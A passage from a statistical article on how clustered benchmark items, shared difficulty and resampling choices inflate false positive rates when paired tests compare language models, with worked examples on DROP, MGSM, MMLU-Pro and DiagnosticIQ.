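The sharp null does not protect against the second term of the formula. Suppose an evaluator asks ten questions about a passage in a single conversation. If the model misreads the passage in its first answer, it may repeat the mistake in the other nine. When copy A of the model makes such a mistake and copy B does not, B scores higher on most of the ten questions, even though the copies are identical. Flipping the signs of the ten differences separately is then invalid even under the sharp null, but flipping all the signs from a conversation together is still valid.

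Few-shot examples, the solved questions an evaluator puts in the prompt to show the model what to do, can cause a larger problem. If the evaluator draws one set for all of A's items and another for all of B's, a lucky draw can help one copy throughout the benchmark. The whole run is then a single independent unit, so grouping the items cannot repair the test. The evaluator could instead draw new examples for every item or repeat the whole benchmark with several draws. Giving both models the same examples also restores exactness under the sharp null, because both copies then have the same chance of success on each item. If the models differ, however, the result may hold only for those examples.

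Reusing a random seed can have the same effect. If an evaluator resets the random number generator to the same seed before every question, a model may give the same answer to every exact duplicate. When this happens and A and B use different seeds, 50 duplicates provide no more information than one.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for planning the size of a benchmark, with a separate term for answers whose random parts are correlated within a cluster. The term covers the shared conversation, but not a draw of examples that affects the whole run.

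### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the uncertainty in a benchmark comparison along the same lines. Prediction noise comes from the different answers a model might give to the same question. Data noise comes from the choice of these questions rather than others that would have been equally good. For a paired difference, the two parts add up to the total variance:

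Var(A − B) = Var_x(E_ε[A − B]) + E_x(Var_ε[A − B]).

Here x is the question and ε is the randomness in the answers. The first term on the right is the data noise and the second is the prediction noise. For two copies of one model, E_ε[A − B] is zero on every question, so the data noise is zero and only prediction noise remains. In the template example, the total of 0.5 consists of 0.04 data noise and 0.46 prediction noise.

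Wang measured data noise and prediction noise for many pairs of models and found that prediction noise is usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. In a comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Wang therefore recommends averaging several answers to each question, which reduces prediction noise and makes smaller differences detectable.

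Averaging answers helps when the questions are independent, but it makes item-level flips less reliable when the questions are clustered. In the template example, averaging ten answers per item reduces the prediction noise from 0.46 to 0.046 while the data noise stays at 0.04, so ICC(D) rises from 0.08 to 0.47. The test now rejects almost every time the templates split unevenly, and an uneven split has probability 0.75. Without averaging, it rejected about half the time. A test that ignores the templates therefore finds a difference between equal models more often when the models are measured more precisely on ten unrepresentative templates. Wang left out clustering for simplicity but noted that correcting for it could matter.

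Lowering the temperature can also shift the balance towards data noise. On CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In his example, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs cannot reduce that variance.

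### A fixed benchmark or a population of questions?

Data noise exists only if the claim extends beyond the questions in the benchmark. Miller assumes it does and treats the questions as a random sample from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population, which lets him study the skill behind the score.

There is a reasonable case against this assumption. Benchmark developers rarely draw questions at random. They write them or collect them from exams and websites, then remove the ones they consider too easy or faulty, so nobody can say exactly which population the result represents. Some claims also concern only a particular list of questions. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public, where a learner only needs to know those answers. Similarly, a company that wants to automate 500 specific tasks only needs to know how well a model does those tasks.

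Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, writes that without a population of prompts, the gap between two models on a benchmark is "a fixed quantity and no hypothesis test is needed". This is true if each model gives the same answers every time it is run. Otherwise prediction noise remains, and a second run on the same items might reverse a small lead.

An evaluator of a fixed benchmark can test whether the models' expected mean scores on exactly these items are equal. Clusters cannot cause false positives in this test as long as the models answer each item independently. Let v_i be the variance of d_i over repeated answers to item i. The sum of the differences has variance Σv_i, but random sign flips produce a variance of Σ(v_i + δ_i²) on average, because they turn A's consistent advantages and disadvantages into noise. The null distribution is therefore too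 wide, if anything, and the test is conservative in a large benchmark. If the ten templates in the example were fixed and split 5–5, the nominal 5% test would reject about 4% of the time with one answer per item, and less than 1% of the time with ten answers per item.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the two targets benchmark accuracy (a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark) and generalized accuracy (its performance on the wider population of similar questions). According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, the usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, for the same reason that the sign-flip test is conservative there. NIST also warns that two models can differ significantly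 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Both results can be correct, so an evaluator has to state which one a claim relies on. Most claims rely on the result about the population. A developer who reports that a new model is better at mathematics expects readers to believe it will also do better on problems outside the benchmark. The population's uncertain boundaries are a good reason to describe it carefully, but a result about only the benchmark's 500 problems still isn't evidence about mathematics in general.

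### Which clusters are a sample?

Even a claim about a population does not require an adjustment for every group of similar items. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023) ask why economists adjust for clustering by state but not by gender, although people of the same gender also resemble one another. They answer that an adjustment is necessary if the researcher sampled some clusters from a larger number or if whole clusters received the same treatment, not because members of a cluster are similar.

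A 2017 version of the paper by Abadie and colleagues contains an example much like the one with templates. A population of ten million people lives in 100 clusters. A treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowers it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect is zero. The researcher samples 1% of the population at random and assigns the treatment to individuals at random. Over 10,000 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals from ordinary standard errors contained the true effect 95% of the time. Clustered standard errors were about seven times larger, and their intervals contained the true effect every time. If the 100 clusters were instead a random sample from 1,000, the clustered standard errors would be correct and the ordinary ones too small.

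In the later version, Abadie and colleagues show that the extra variance from sampling clusters is proportional to

(1 − q) Σ_m n_m² (τ_m − τ)²,

where q is the share of all clusters that the researcher samples, n_m is the size of cluster m, τ_m is the average effect in that cluster and τ is the overall average effect. In a comparison of models, τ_m is A's average lead in cluster m. The extra variance disappears if A's lead is the same in every cluster, or if the benchmark includes every cluster that the claim covers. Intermediate cases are possible. A benchmark that used 30 of the 40 templates in existence would have a quarter of the extra variance of one that drew 30 from an unlimited supply.

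Clustering unnecessarily can inflate the standard error. Abadie and colleagues estimated the effect of attending college on earnings from the census records of 2.6 million Americans. The ordinary standard error was 0.0012, and clustering by state raised it to 0.0269. A version corrected for the data including every state gave 0.0035. Researchers cannot tell from the data alone which version is right, because information about how the clusters were sampled "must come from outside the sample".

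To decide which items in a benchmark to group, an analyst can ask what would change in a second edition. Miller lists DROP, QuAC, RACE and SQuAD as benchmarks with several questions about each of many independently selected passages. A second edition would have new passages, so the passages are a sample, and the analyst should group the questions about each passage. MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. A new edition would probably have new problems in the same languages, so the analyst should group the translations of each problem rather than all the problems in each language.

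Subject categories are usually fixed. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, as clusters when comparing neighbours among the top ten models. He calls a pair unresolved if the benchmark is too small to detect a gap of the observed size 80% of the time with a 5% test. Four of the nine pairs were unresolved when questions were treated as independent, and six were when they were clustered by subject. But a second edition of MMLU-Pro would presumably cover the same 14 subjects. If model A is better at law and model B at chemistry, both advantages are part of the average that the benchmark is meant to measure. Kotawala's adjustment is appropriate for a claim about academic subjects in general, including those MMLU-Pro leaves out, but it exaggerates the uncertainty of a claim about these 14 subjects.

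Templates can be fixed or sampled. Lamberti defines his population as "the set of tasks these templates can generate", which makes the templates fixed. If his generator drew the tasks independently, the similarity between tasks does not make his tests too optimistic for that population, though he worries that it might. His worry is justified for claims about R scripts in general, because his templates are then a small and possibly unrepresentative selection.

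### Skewed differences

Even when items are independent, the sign-flip test is guaranteed to be exact under the average null only if the differences are also symmetric around zero. With right-or-wrong scores and one answer per item, a mean of zero ensures this, because it makes +1 and −1 equally likely. With partial credit, the differences can average zero without being symmetric. Suppose A beats B by 1 point on 90% of items and loses by 9 points on the other 10%. The mean difference is zero, but 35% of ten-item benchmarks contain none of the items on which A loses. A then wins all ten, p is 2/1,024, and the test rejects the null. With 1,000 items, the false positive rate is close to 5%, because the sign-flip distribution of the mean and its true distribution are both nearly normal, with about the same variance.

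Statisticians often divide a difference by its standard error in a permutation test, which can correct the test when the permuted data have the wrong variance. In the sign-flip test, dividing by the ordinary standard error does not change the p-value. Flipping signs leaves the sum of the squared differences unchanged, so the sign patterns with the largest means also have the largest ratios of mean to standard error.

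A standard error that allows for clusters does change the result. Miller's version for paired differences is

SE = (1/n) √(Σ_c (Σ_i (d_ic − d̄))²),

where d_ic is the difference on item i of cluster c and d̄ is the mean of all n differences. If the analyst recomputes this after each set of flips, the ratio has a standard deviation of about 1 in both the real and the flipped data. Even flips of single items then give approximately the right error rate under the average null, provided that there are many independent clusters and none of them dominates.

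## How large is the error when dependent items are flipped one at a time?

If the items in a cluster tend to favour the same model, flipping them one at a time produces gaps that vary too little. The rate at which the test then rejects a true null hypothesis depends mainly on the ratio of the real gap's variance to the variance of the flipped gaps.

### The covariances that flipping removes

Let S be the sum of the paired differences d_1, …, d_n, and suppose the average null is true, so that each d_i has mean zero. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances between its terms:

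Var(S) = Σ_i Σ_j Cov(d_i, d_j).

The n terms with i = j are the variances of the individual items' differences. The other n² − n terms are zero if the items are independent, and many are positive if items from one cluster tend to favour the same model.

The sign-flip test replaces S with Σ s_i d_i, where each s_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For two different items, the product s_i s_j is also equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the covariance between their flipped terms is zero. The flipped sums therefore have variance Σ d_i², which over many benchmarks averages Σ Var(d_i) and omits the covariances between items.

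Now suppose that the items come in clusters of m, that each difference has variance σ², and that two differences have correlation ICC(D) if they share a cluster and zero otherwise. Every item has m − 1 partners in its cluster, so

Var(S) = nσ² × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC(D)].

The flipped sums have a variance of about nσ², so the factor in square brackets is the ratio of the two variances. This ratio is the design effect (DE), and the effective sample size is n/DE. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to safety benchmarks, whose prompts often come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. With an ICC of 0.1, clusters of 10 items give a design effect of 1.9. Clusters of 25 give 3.4, which reduces the effective sample size to about 0.29n.

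Even a tiny correlation matters in a large cluster, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the cluster's size. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) stress this in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, their guide for economists. In Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, the average subject has about 859 questions. If subjects were the right clusters, an ICC(D) of 0.01 would give a design effect of 9.6.

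When clusters differ in size, the m in the formula should be Σ m_c²/n, where m_c is the size of cluster c, rather than the plain average. Suppose 19 passages have 5 questions each and one has 105. The average is 10, which gives a design effect of 1.9 at an ICC(D) of 0.1, but the correct value is 6.65. Kaur and Kotawala both use the plain average, which understates the design effect when cluster sizes vary and the correlation is positive.

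The formula also assumes the same correlation for every pair of items in a cluster. Miller's clustered standard error avoids this assumption by adding up the observed products of deviations within each cluster. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests comparing the two calculations, since a difference between them is a sign that the correlation varies.

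### Why the Mantel test needs two dependent variables

The Mantel test goes wrong only if both of its variables are autocorrelated, whereas dependence in the differences is enough to invalidate the sign-flip test. A statistic simpler than Mantel's r shows where this contrast comes from. Let T = Σ x_i y_i be the cross-product of two variables with mean zero. If x and y are independent of each other, the average of x_i y_i x_j y_j is the average of x_i x_j times the average of y_i y_j, and so

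Var(T) = Σ_i Σ_j Cov(x_i, x_j) × Cov(y_i, y_j).

Shuffling x among the sites destroys its autocorrelation, so roughly speaking only the terms with i = j survive. If the sites form clusters of m, with correlations ρ_x and ρ_y within a cluster, the true variance is larger than the shuffled one by the factor

1 + (m − 1) × ρ_x × ρ_y.

Economists call this the Moulton factor. Moulton studied regressions whose errors are correlated within groups in *Random group effects and the precision of regression estimates* (1986). If clusters contain ten sites and both correlations are 0.5, the factor is 3.25. If either correlation is zero, the factor is 1, which agrees with Guillot and Rousset's condition that one variable must be free of autocorrelation.

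In a comparison of models, x is the difference d_i and y is the sign in front of each difference. In the real data, this sign is +1 for every item because the analyst always subtracts B's score from A's. Since the sign doesn't vary within any cluster, ρ_y = 1 and the factor becomes 1 + (m − 1) × ICC(D). With ten items per cluster and an ICC(D) of 0.5, the factor is 5.5.

Strictly speaking, a constant has no correlation, and its mean here is 1 rather than zero. A more general identity for independent x and y, which *Systematically missing confounders in individual participant data meta-analysis of observational cohort studies* uses to combine medical studies, covers both cases:

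Cov(x_i y_i, x_j y_j) = Cov(x_i, x_j) Cov(y_i, y_j) + E(x_i) E(x_j) Cov(y_i, y_j) + E(y_i) E(y_j) Cov(x_i, x_j).

If both variables have mean zero, only the first term on the right remains. If y is always 1, only the last term remains, and it equals Cov(x_i, x_j).

The predictor's correlation within clusters can even reverse the direction of the error. *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) simulates a regression on 40 clusters of ten observations, with an error correlation of 0.771 within each cluster. For a predictor that is constant within each cluster, the coefficient's true variance is 7.94 times what it would be with independent errors. For a predictor that varies only within clusters and averages zero in each, the ratio is 0.23. The Moulton factor gives both figures. The first predictor has a within-cluster correlation of 1, so its factor is 1 + 9 × 0.771. Ten values that sum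 to zero have an average correlation of −1/9 with one another, so the second predictor's factor is 1 − 0.771.

The same sum of products appears in time series of brain activity. In *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) correlated the activity of one region in one person's brain with that of 114 regions in another person's. About six correlations (5%) should have been significant by chance, but a test that ignored autocorrelation found about 40 (35%). After a correction for autocorrelation, three were significant. The 35% is a rough figure because all 114 correlations share one series, but it is still far above 5%. Afyouni and colleagues credit Maurice Bartlett with first pointing out, in 1935, that dependence between observations is a bigger problem than a non-normal distribution. A permutation test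 that flips items one at a time solves the problem of non-normality but not that of dependence.

The same logic applies less simply to Mantel's r, because it is calculated from distances between pairs of sites and autocorrelation can also raise its average above zero. The Moulton factor helps explain why both variables must be autocorrelated, but it does not directly give the error rate of a Mantel test.

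### From the design effect to the false positive rate

With many clusters, S is approximately normal. A nominal 5% test rejects when S lies more than 1.96 standard deviations of the flipped sums from zero. Because the true standard deviation is √DE times larger, this cut-off is only 1.96/√DE true standard deviations away. The actual size is therefore

2Φ(−1.96/√DE),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

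| Design effect | Actual size of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 11% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 10 | 54% |

For the benchmark with ten templates of 100 items each and an ICC(D) of 0.08, the design effect is 8.9 and the formula gives a rejection rate of 51%, which agrees with the rate of about one half in that example.

Adding questions about the same passages makes the error worse. The next table assumes 20 passages and an ICC(D) of 0.1.

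| Questions per passage | Items | Design effect | Effective sample size | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1.4 | 71 | 10% |
| 10 | 200 | 1.9 | 105 | 16% |
| 25 | 500 | 3.4 | 147 | 29% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 10.9 | 183 | 55% |

The effective sample size here can never exceed 200, the number of passages divided by ICC(D). Extra questions still make the estimated gap slightly more precise, but they shrink the spread of the flipped means much faster than the true uncertainty. MacKinnon and colleagues describe the same pattern in simulations of economic data, where ignoring the larger clusters makes false positives more frequent as the sample grows without new clusters.

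A reader who knows the design effect can correct a published p-value. A two-sided p of 0.001 corresponds to a result 3.29 standard errors from zero. A design effect of 4 doubles the standard error, so the result is only 1.65 standard errors from zero and p is 0.10. Treating the effective sample size as a literal count is less safe, for example by dividing the counts in a McNemar test by the design effect and then running the exact test. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in a binomial formula is only a rough approximation, because the design effect describes the variance and not the whole distribution.

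The wrong variance also causes errors when the models do differ. In a discussion of permutation tests for correlation, Ritzwoller and colleagues point out that a mismatch between the two variances can produce many directional errors, in which the test declares the wrong sign. If the design effect is 4 and A is better by a quarter of the true standard error, the item-level test declares B significantly better 11% of the time, compared with 1.4% for a test with the correct variance.

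### Why the ICC of the raw scores is the wrong one

The ICC of one model's scores is easy to calculate, but it includes difficulty that both models share. Suppose each model's scores have a variance of 0.25, of which 0.10 comes from how hard the passage is for both models, 0.01 from the model's own strength or weakness on the passage, and 0.14 from chance that is independent for every answer. The ICC of the raw scores is then 0.11/0.25, or 0.44. With ten questions per passage, this would mean a design effect of 5.0 and an actual size of 38%.

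Subtracting B's score from A's cancels the shared difficulty and doubles the other two variance components. ICC(D) is then 0.02/0.30 ≈ 0.07, the design effect is 1.6, and the test's actual size is 12%.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions generated from a set of rules, shows a similar contrast. Its raw scores have a design effect of about 40, which would turn a p-value of 0.05 into 0.76. But in the paper's comparison of the top two models, a test that treats each rule as a unit gives a p-value only about three times as large as a test that treats the questions as independent.

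Applying the raw design effect to a comparison of models can even adjust the error in the wrong direction. *Who Gets Named* (2026) put 120 prompts to four models, five times each. The answers to one prompt had an ICC of 0.258, so with 20 answers per prompt the design effect is 5.9, and the 2,400 answers are equivalent to only 407 independent ones. The paper corrects for clustering with a design effect calculated within each group when it compares groups of prompts, but it applies no such design effect when it compares models. Every model answered every prompt, so any effect a prompt has on all models alike cancels out, which makes the comparison more precise.

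ICC(D) can also be much larger than the raw ICC. Suppose that the variance of 0.25 includes 0.23 from the difficulty of individual questions, which both models share, 0.01 from the model's own strength on the passage, and 0.01 from chance. The raw ICC is 0.01/0.25, or 0.04. Subtracting one model's scores from the other's removes the 0.23 and doubles the other two components, so ICC(D) is 0.02/0.04, or 0.5. Abadie and colleagues found a similar problem in a regression. The errors and the predictor both had within-cluster correlations close to zero, so the Moulton factor implied no adjustment, but clustering still made a substantial difference to the standard error. The errors and the predictor were not independent of each other, and the standard error depended on the within-cluster correlation of their product.

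A negative ICC(D) makes the test conservative, so it rarely finds a false difference but can miss real ones. This could happen if a benchmark's author gave each passage one question that suits model A and another that suits model B. For clusters of two, an ICC(D) of −0.5 gives a design effect of 0.5 and an actual size of 0.6%.

A slightly negative estimate may just be noise. Kotawala obtained values just below zero for two of his nine pairs of models and used a design effect of 1 for them. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* similarly uses the variance for data without autocorrelation when the estimated variance of a correlation is negative, since a true variance can't be.

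### Eight passages with five questions each

Suppose a benchmark has eight passages with five questions each. Model A beats model B on every question about six of the passages and loses to B on every question about the other two, so A wins 30 questions and B wins 10.

Flipping questions one at a time treats this result as 40 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30–10, in either direction, is 0.002, so the lead looks highly significant.

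If the analyst flips all five questions about a passage together, there are only 2⁸ = 256 patterns. A wins at least six of the eight passages in 28 + 8 + 1 = 37 of them, and B does in another 37. The p-value is 74/256, or 0.29, so the evidence that A would also win on new passages is weak.

Suppose that a benchmark has eight passages with five questions each, that each passage is equally likely to favour either model, and that the favoured model wins all five questions. A nominal 5% item-level test on the 40 questions rejects when one model wins at least 27, which requires winning at least six passages. This happens in 74 of the 256 equally likely outcomes, so the test's false positive rate is 29%.

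In this example, ICC(D) is 1 and the design effect is 5, so the normal formula gives an actual size of 38%. This differs from 29% because only a few totals are possible with eight passages. With so few clusters, the formula is a rough guide to how large the problem is.

### Two errors in the unpaired shuffle

The unpaired test, which pools all the scores and shuffles the model labels, also ignores the correlation r between the two models' scores on the same item. If each score has variance σ², a paired difference has variance 2σ²(1 − r), but the shuffle produces gaps that vary as if it were 2σ². The true variance of the gap divided by the shuffled variance is therefore

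(1 − r) × DE,

where DE is still the design effect of the differences. A high r makes the test too strict and clustering makes it too lenient, so the two errors can offset each other. The table gives the actual size of a nominal 5% test, again from the normal formula.

| Test | DE = 1 | DE = 2 | DE = 4 | DE = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flips, any r | 5% | 17% | 33% | 54% |
| Unpaired, r = 0.3 | 2% | 10% | 24% | 46% |
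| Unpaired, r = 0.5 | 0.6% | 5% | 17% | 38% |
| Unpaired, r = 0.8 | below 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% | 17% |

Kotawala's data suggest that r is often large enough to matter. Between models ranked next to each other in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, r ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. He also examined 40 comparisons of smaller models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. An unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired test to detect the same gap, close to the theoretical value of 1/(1 − r). For a pair of models at that median, a design effect of 2.15 would bring the unpaired test back to a size of 5%.

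This would be an accident that an analyst can't rely on, because both r and the design effect differ from one pair of models to another. On the same leaderboard, the unpaired test can be far too strict for one pair and far too lenient for another.

### Why relabelling single items cannot reveal clustering

An analyst can try to measure the false positive rate on a real benchmark by making the null hypothesis true artificially. *Measured or Real?* did this by relabelling the models at random within each item. False differences appeared in 5.0% to 7.0% of the relabelled benchmarks, close to the nominal 5%.

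The ARC comparison is useful evidence about some parts of the method. It covers 105 pairs of models, each under two prompt settings, and one critical value must keep the chance of any false positive near 5%. The relabelling keeps each model's scores on an item under both settings together, so it preserves the dependence between models and between settings within an item.

However, the relabelling removes the covariances between different items, just as sign flips do. The confidence intervals under test also omit these covariances, because their standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n. The relabelled gaps and the intervals would therefore agree even on a heavily clustered benchmark.

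In the example with eight passages, relabelling each question separately would turn the data into 40 independent coin tosses. On the relabelled data, the item-level test would reject 3.8% of the time and look slightly conservative, but its true false positive rate is 29%. Hard passages would still be hard after relabelling, so an analyst who checked only the raw scores might not notice the change.

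A second check in the paper flips the sign of each item's gap separately, so it also ignores any dependence between items. The paper states that its guarantee assumes an independent sample of items. However, its MMLU items are the first 2,365 four-option questions in the test set, not a random selection, and neighbouring questions in a benchmark may well share a subject or a source.

To detect the problem, an analyst would have to reassign the names once per passage, moving all of that passage's questions together. In the example, this would reproduce the 29%.

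## How dependent are the items of real benchmarks?

Most published measurements of dependence between benchmark items use the raw scores of one model at a time, so they do not give ICC(D) directly.

### Passages and translations

Miller used real scores from Anthropic's models to calculate the standard error of the average score on each of three benchmarks, first as if all questions were independent and then with clustering. On DROP and RACE-H, a cluster is the questions about one passage. On MGSM, it is the translations of one problem. The table gives standard errors in points out of 100. Its last two columns are derived from Miller's figures. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the unclustered one, and the ICC assumes clusters of equal size.

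| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Design effect | ICC of raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

Accounting for the dependence between questions widens DROP's 95% confidence interval from ±0.9 to ±2.6 points, and its 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H has only about three questions per passage, so its design effect could not be much above 3 even if a model always got all of a passage's questions right or all of them wrong. Its low ICC shows that answers to questions on the same passage are also only weakly related. The design effects of these two reading comprehension benchmarks differ almost eightfold.

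The MGSM figure may be out of date. Its ordinary standard error fits an accuracy of about 75%, but *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports average accuracies above 90% for recent models. The ICC at that level depends on whether the remaining errors come from problems the model can't solve, which it usually gets wrong in all ten versions, or from bad translations, which each affect only one version.

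Miller also gives a clustered standard error for the difference between two models on MGSM, but he invented those models and their scores as an illustration. To get from raw scores to differences, an analyst needs two correlations. One is r, the correlation between the two models' scores on the same item. The other, r_c, is the correlation between their average scores across repeated samples of clusters. If the models have equal variances and equal raw design effects, then

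design effect of the differences = raw design effect × (1 − r_c)/(1 − r).

Pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − r when items are independent, and by 1 − r_c when whole clusters vary. Shared difficulty therefore lowers the design effect only if the models' scores correlate more strongly across whole passages than across single questions. If r_c equals r, the differences on DROP have the full design effect of 9.3, and a nominal 5% sign-flip test on single questions has an actual size of 52%. If r_c is high enough to halve the design effect, the size is still 36%.

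### Agreement between models

Many benchmarks have no passages or other obvious clusters. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find dependence from the scores alone. They collected the results of 8 to 14 models on each of four benchmarks: ANLI (logical inference), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a text), CommonsenseQA and CNN/Daily Mail (summarizing news). They used 1,005 to 1,221 items from each benchmark.

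The paper arranges the scores in a table with a row for each item and a column for each model, and measures how similar the rows are to one another. It then shuffles each column separately, which keeps every model's average but mixes scores from different items in each row. On several measures, the real rows were significantly more alike than the shuffled ones, and the paper concludes that performance is correlated across items.

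This test also rejects when items differ only in difficulty. Suppose a benchmark author draws items independently from a large pool in which every model gets the easy half right and the hard half wrong. Each row then contains only ones or only zeros. Shuffling the columns separately produces mixed rows, so the test rejects, even though no item depends on any other and every paired difference is zero. The test detects the tendency of models to get the same items wrong, which is the correlation r. It can't detect clusters of neighbouring items, because reordering the rows leaves all the similarities unchanged.

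Hamming similarity, one of the measures, cannot detect even that agreement. It is the share of models that have the same result on two items. A model that is right on k of n items has the same result on k(k − 1)/2 + (n − k)(n − k − 1)/2 pairs of items, whatever order its results are in. Shuffling therefore never changes the average similarity, so the p-values of 0.52 to 0.60 that Ailem and colleagues report for it carry no information about whether the items are dependent.

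They also gave the items unequal weights to see whether the models' ranking would change. In some schemes, they grouped items with similar results, then either kept one item per group or weighted each item by its distance from the group's most typical member. Models moved by up to five places. This shows that rankings depend on the mix of items, but keeping only a few items also makes the scores noisier, which can change ranks by itself.

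In another scheme, they drew 100,000 sets of weights at random. A model's score could change by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks, and the top two models on ANLI changed places in about half the draws. Independent items would produce changes of this size. Drawing weights this way is the Bayesian bootstrap, a method for estimating sampling error that treats items as independent. For a model with 70% accuracy on 1,200 items, it gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the highest and lowest of 100,000 draws should be about 12 points apart. The reversals on ANLI show that its top two models were nearly tied.

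Ailem and colleagues then asked whether items with similar meanings get similar results. They regressed the similarity of two items' results on the similarity of their texts. Like the Mantel test, this regression relates two sets of pairwise measurements on the same units. Because each item appears in many pairs, they ran a separate regression for each item and compared the coefficients with those from 1,000 shuffled tables.

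They found a significant link for CNN/Daily Mail, where, for example, articles about the economy had similar results. On ANLI, they found no link with the text of the items, but they did find one with a field in which people had explained why a model got the item wrong, for example because it could not do arithmetic. They found no strong link for HellaSwag or CommonsenseQA.

However, a test comparing the whole distribution of coefficients with the shuffled ones gave p-values below 0.00002 on all four benchmarks, including the two without a strong link. This is probably because shuffling the columns separately destroys the agreement between models as well as any link with meaning, so the shuffled similarities, and therefore the shuffled coefficients, vary too little. The Mantel test has the same kind of fault. Shuffling whole rows would break the link with meaning but keep the agreement between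 models.

The ANLI result still suggests looking for clusters among items that need the same skill. For example, if one model is better at arithmetic than another, it will tend to win all the items that need arithmetic, whatever their subject. Such items would have a positive ICC(D) even though their texts have little in common.

### DiagnosticIQ and the effect of shared difficulty

*DiagnosticIQ* lets us compare raw scores and differences on the same benchmark. Software generated its 6,690 multiple-choice questions from 118 rules that engineers wrote to detect faults in building equipment, such as chillers and boilers. Each rule lists sensor conditions and the repairs to consider when they occur. The software turned each combination of conditions that triggers a rule into a separate scenario, paired it with the rule's repairs, and varied the wording and the other answer options. Many questions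 from the same rule therefore share a correct answer.

The paper analyses how the 5,180 questions that ask for the most relevant repair cluster by rule, with about 44 questions per rule. It reports raw ICCs of 0.87 to 0.91 for the 30 models, a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130.

Other results in *DiagnosticIQ* contradict these figures. With right-or-wrong scores, an ICC of 0.9 means a model gets nearly all the questions from a rule right or nearly all of them wrong. For a model with 75% accuracy overall, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.41 across rules. The paper reports an average standard deviation of 0.222, which implies an ICC of 0.2 to 0.25, and only 7.3% of rule-model pairs have an accuracy of exactly 0% or 100%.

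The confidence intervals imply a similar ICC. Those that treat each rule as one observation are 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones, which corresponds to a design effect of about 10 and an ICC of 0.22. The published value of 0.9 is probably the reliability of a rule's average score, which differs from the ICC and rises with the number of questions. For 44 questions with an ICC of 0.2, the reliability is 44 × 0.2/(1 + 43 × 0.2), or 0.92. The effective sample size is therefore closer to 500 than to 130.

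For the top two models, the paper gives a paired test at both levels:

| Unit of analysis | Units | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 5,180 | 1.43 | 0.154 |
| Rule | 116 | 0.66 | 0.507 |

The roughly threefold difference between the p-values is a poor measure of the design effect, because a p-value can't exceed 1. Even a design effect of 40 would have raised 0.154 only about fivefold, to 0.82. The t-values are more informative. The gap between the models is nearly the same at both levels, so the fall in t means the standard error slightly more than doubles. The design effect of the differences is therefore about 5, and ICC(D) is about 0.1. A nominal 5% test on single questions would have an actual size of about 38%.

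Shared difficulty explains part of the drop from 40 to 5. The top two models by plain accuracy on these questions are Claude Opus 4.6, with 77.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 76.6%. Their accuracies, confidence intervals and t-values imply that each has a raw design effect of about 12. Their scores on single questions have a correlation of about 0.53, and their rule averages have a correlation of about 0.80. The formula above gives 12 × 0.20/0.47, or about 5, so shared difficulty cuts the design effect by more than half. The rest of the apparent drop is because the published figure of 40 is too high.

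A design effect of 5 is enough to change a conclusion in *DiagnosticIQ*, which also rates the models on the Elo scale and estimates the uncertainty by resampling individual questions. Claude Opus 4.6 is rated 1727 (interval 1711 to 1742) and GPT-5.4 is rated 1692 (interval 1678 to 1708). In an appendix, *DiagnosticIQ* calls this lead statistically distinguishable. If the ratings have a similar design effect, the intervals should be about 2.2 times as wide, and they would overlap. *DiagnosticIQ* says in its main text that the ratings do not separate the leading models, because the resampling ignored the grouping of questions by rule. No pair among the four closest models differs significantly when each rule counts as one observation.

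### Nine pairs of models on MMLU-Pro

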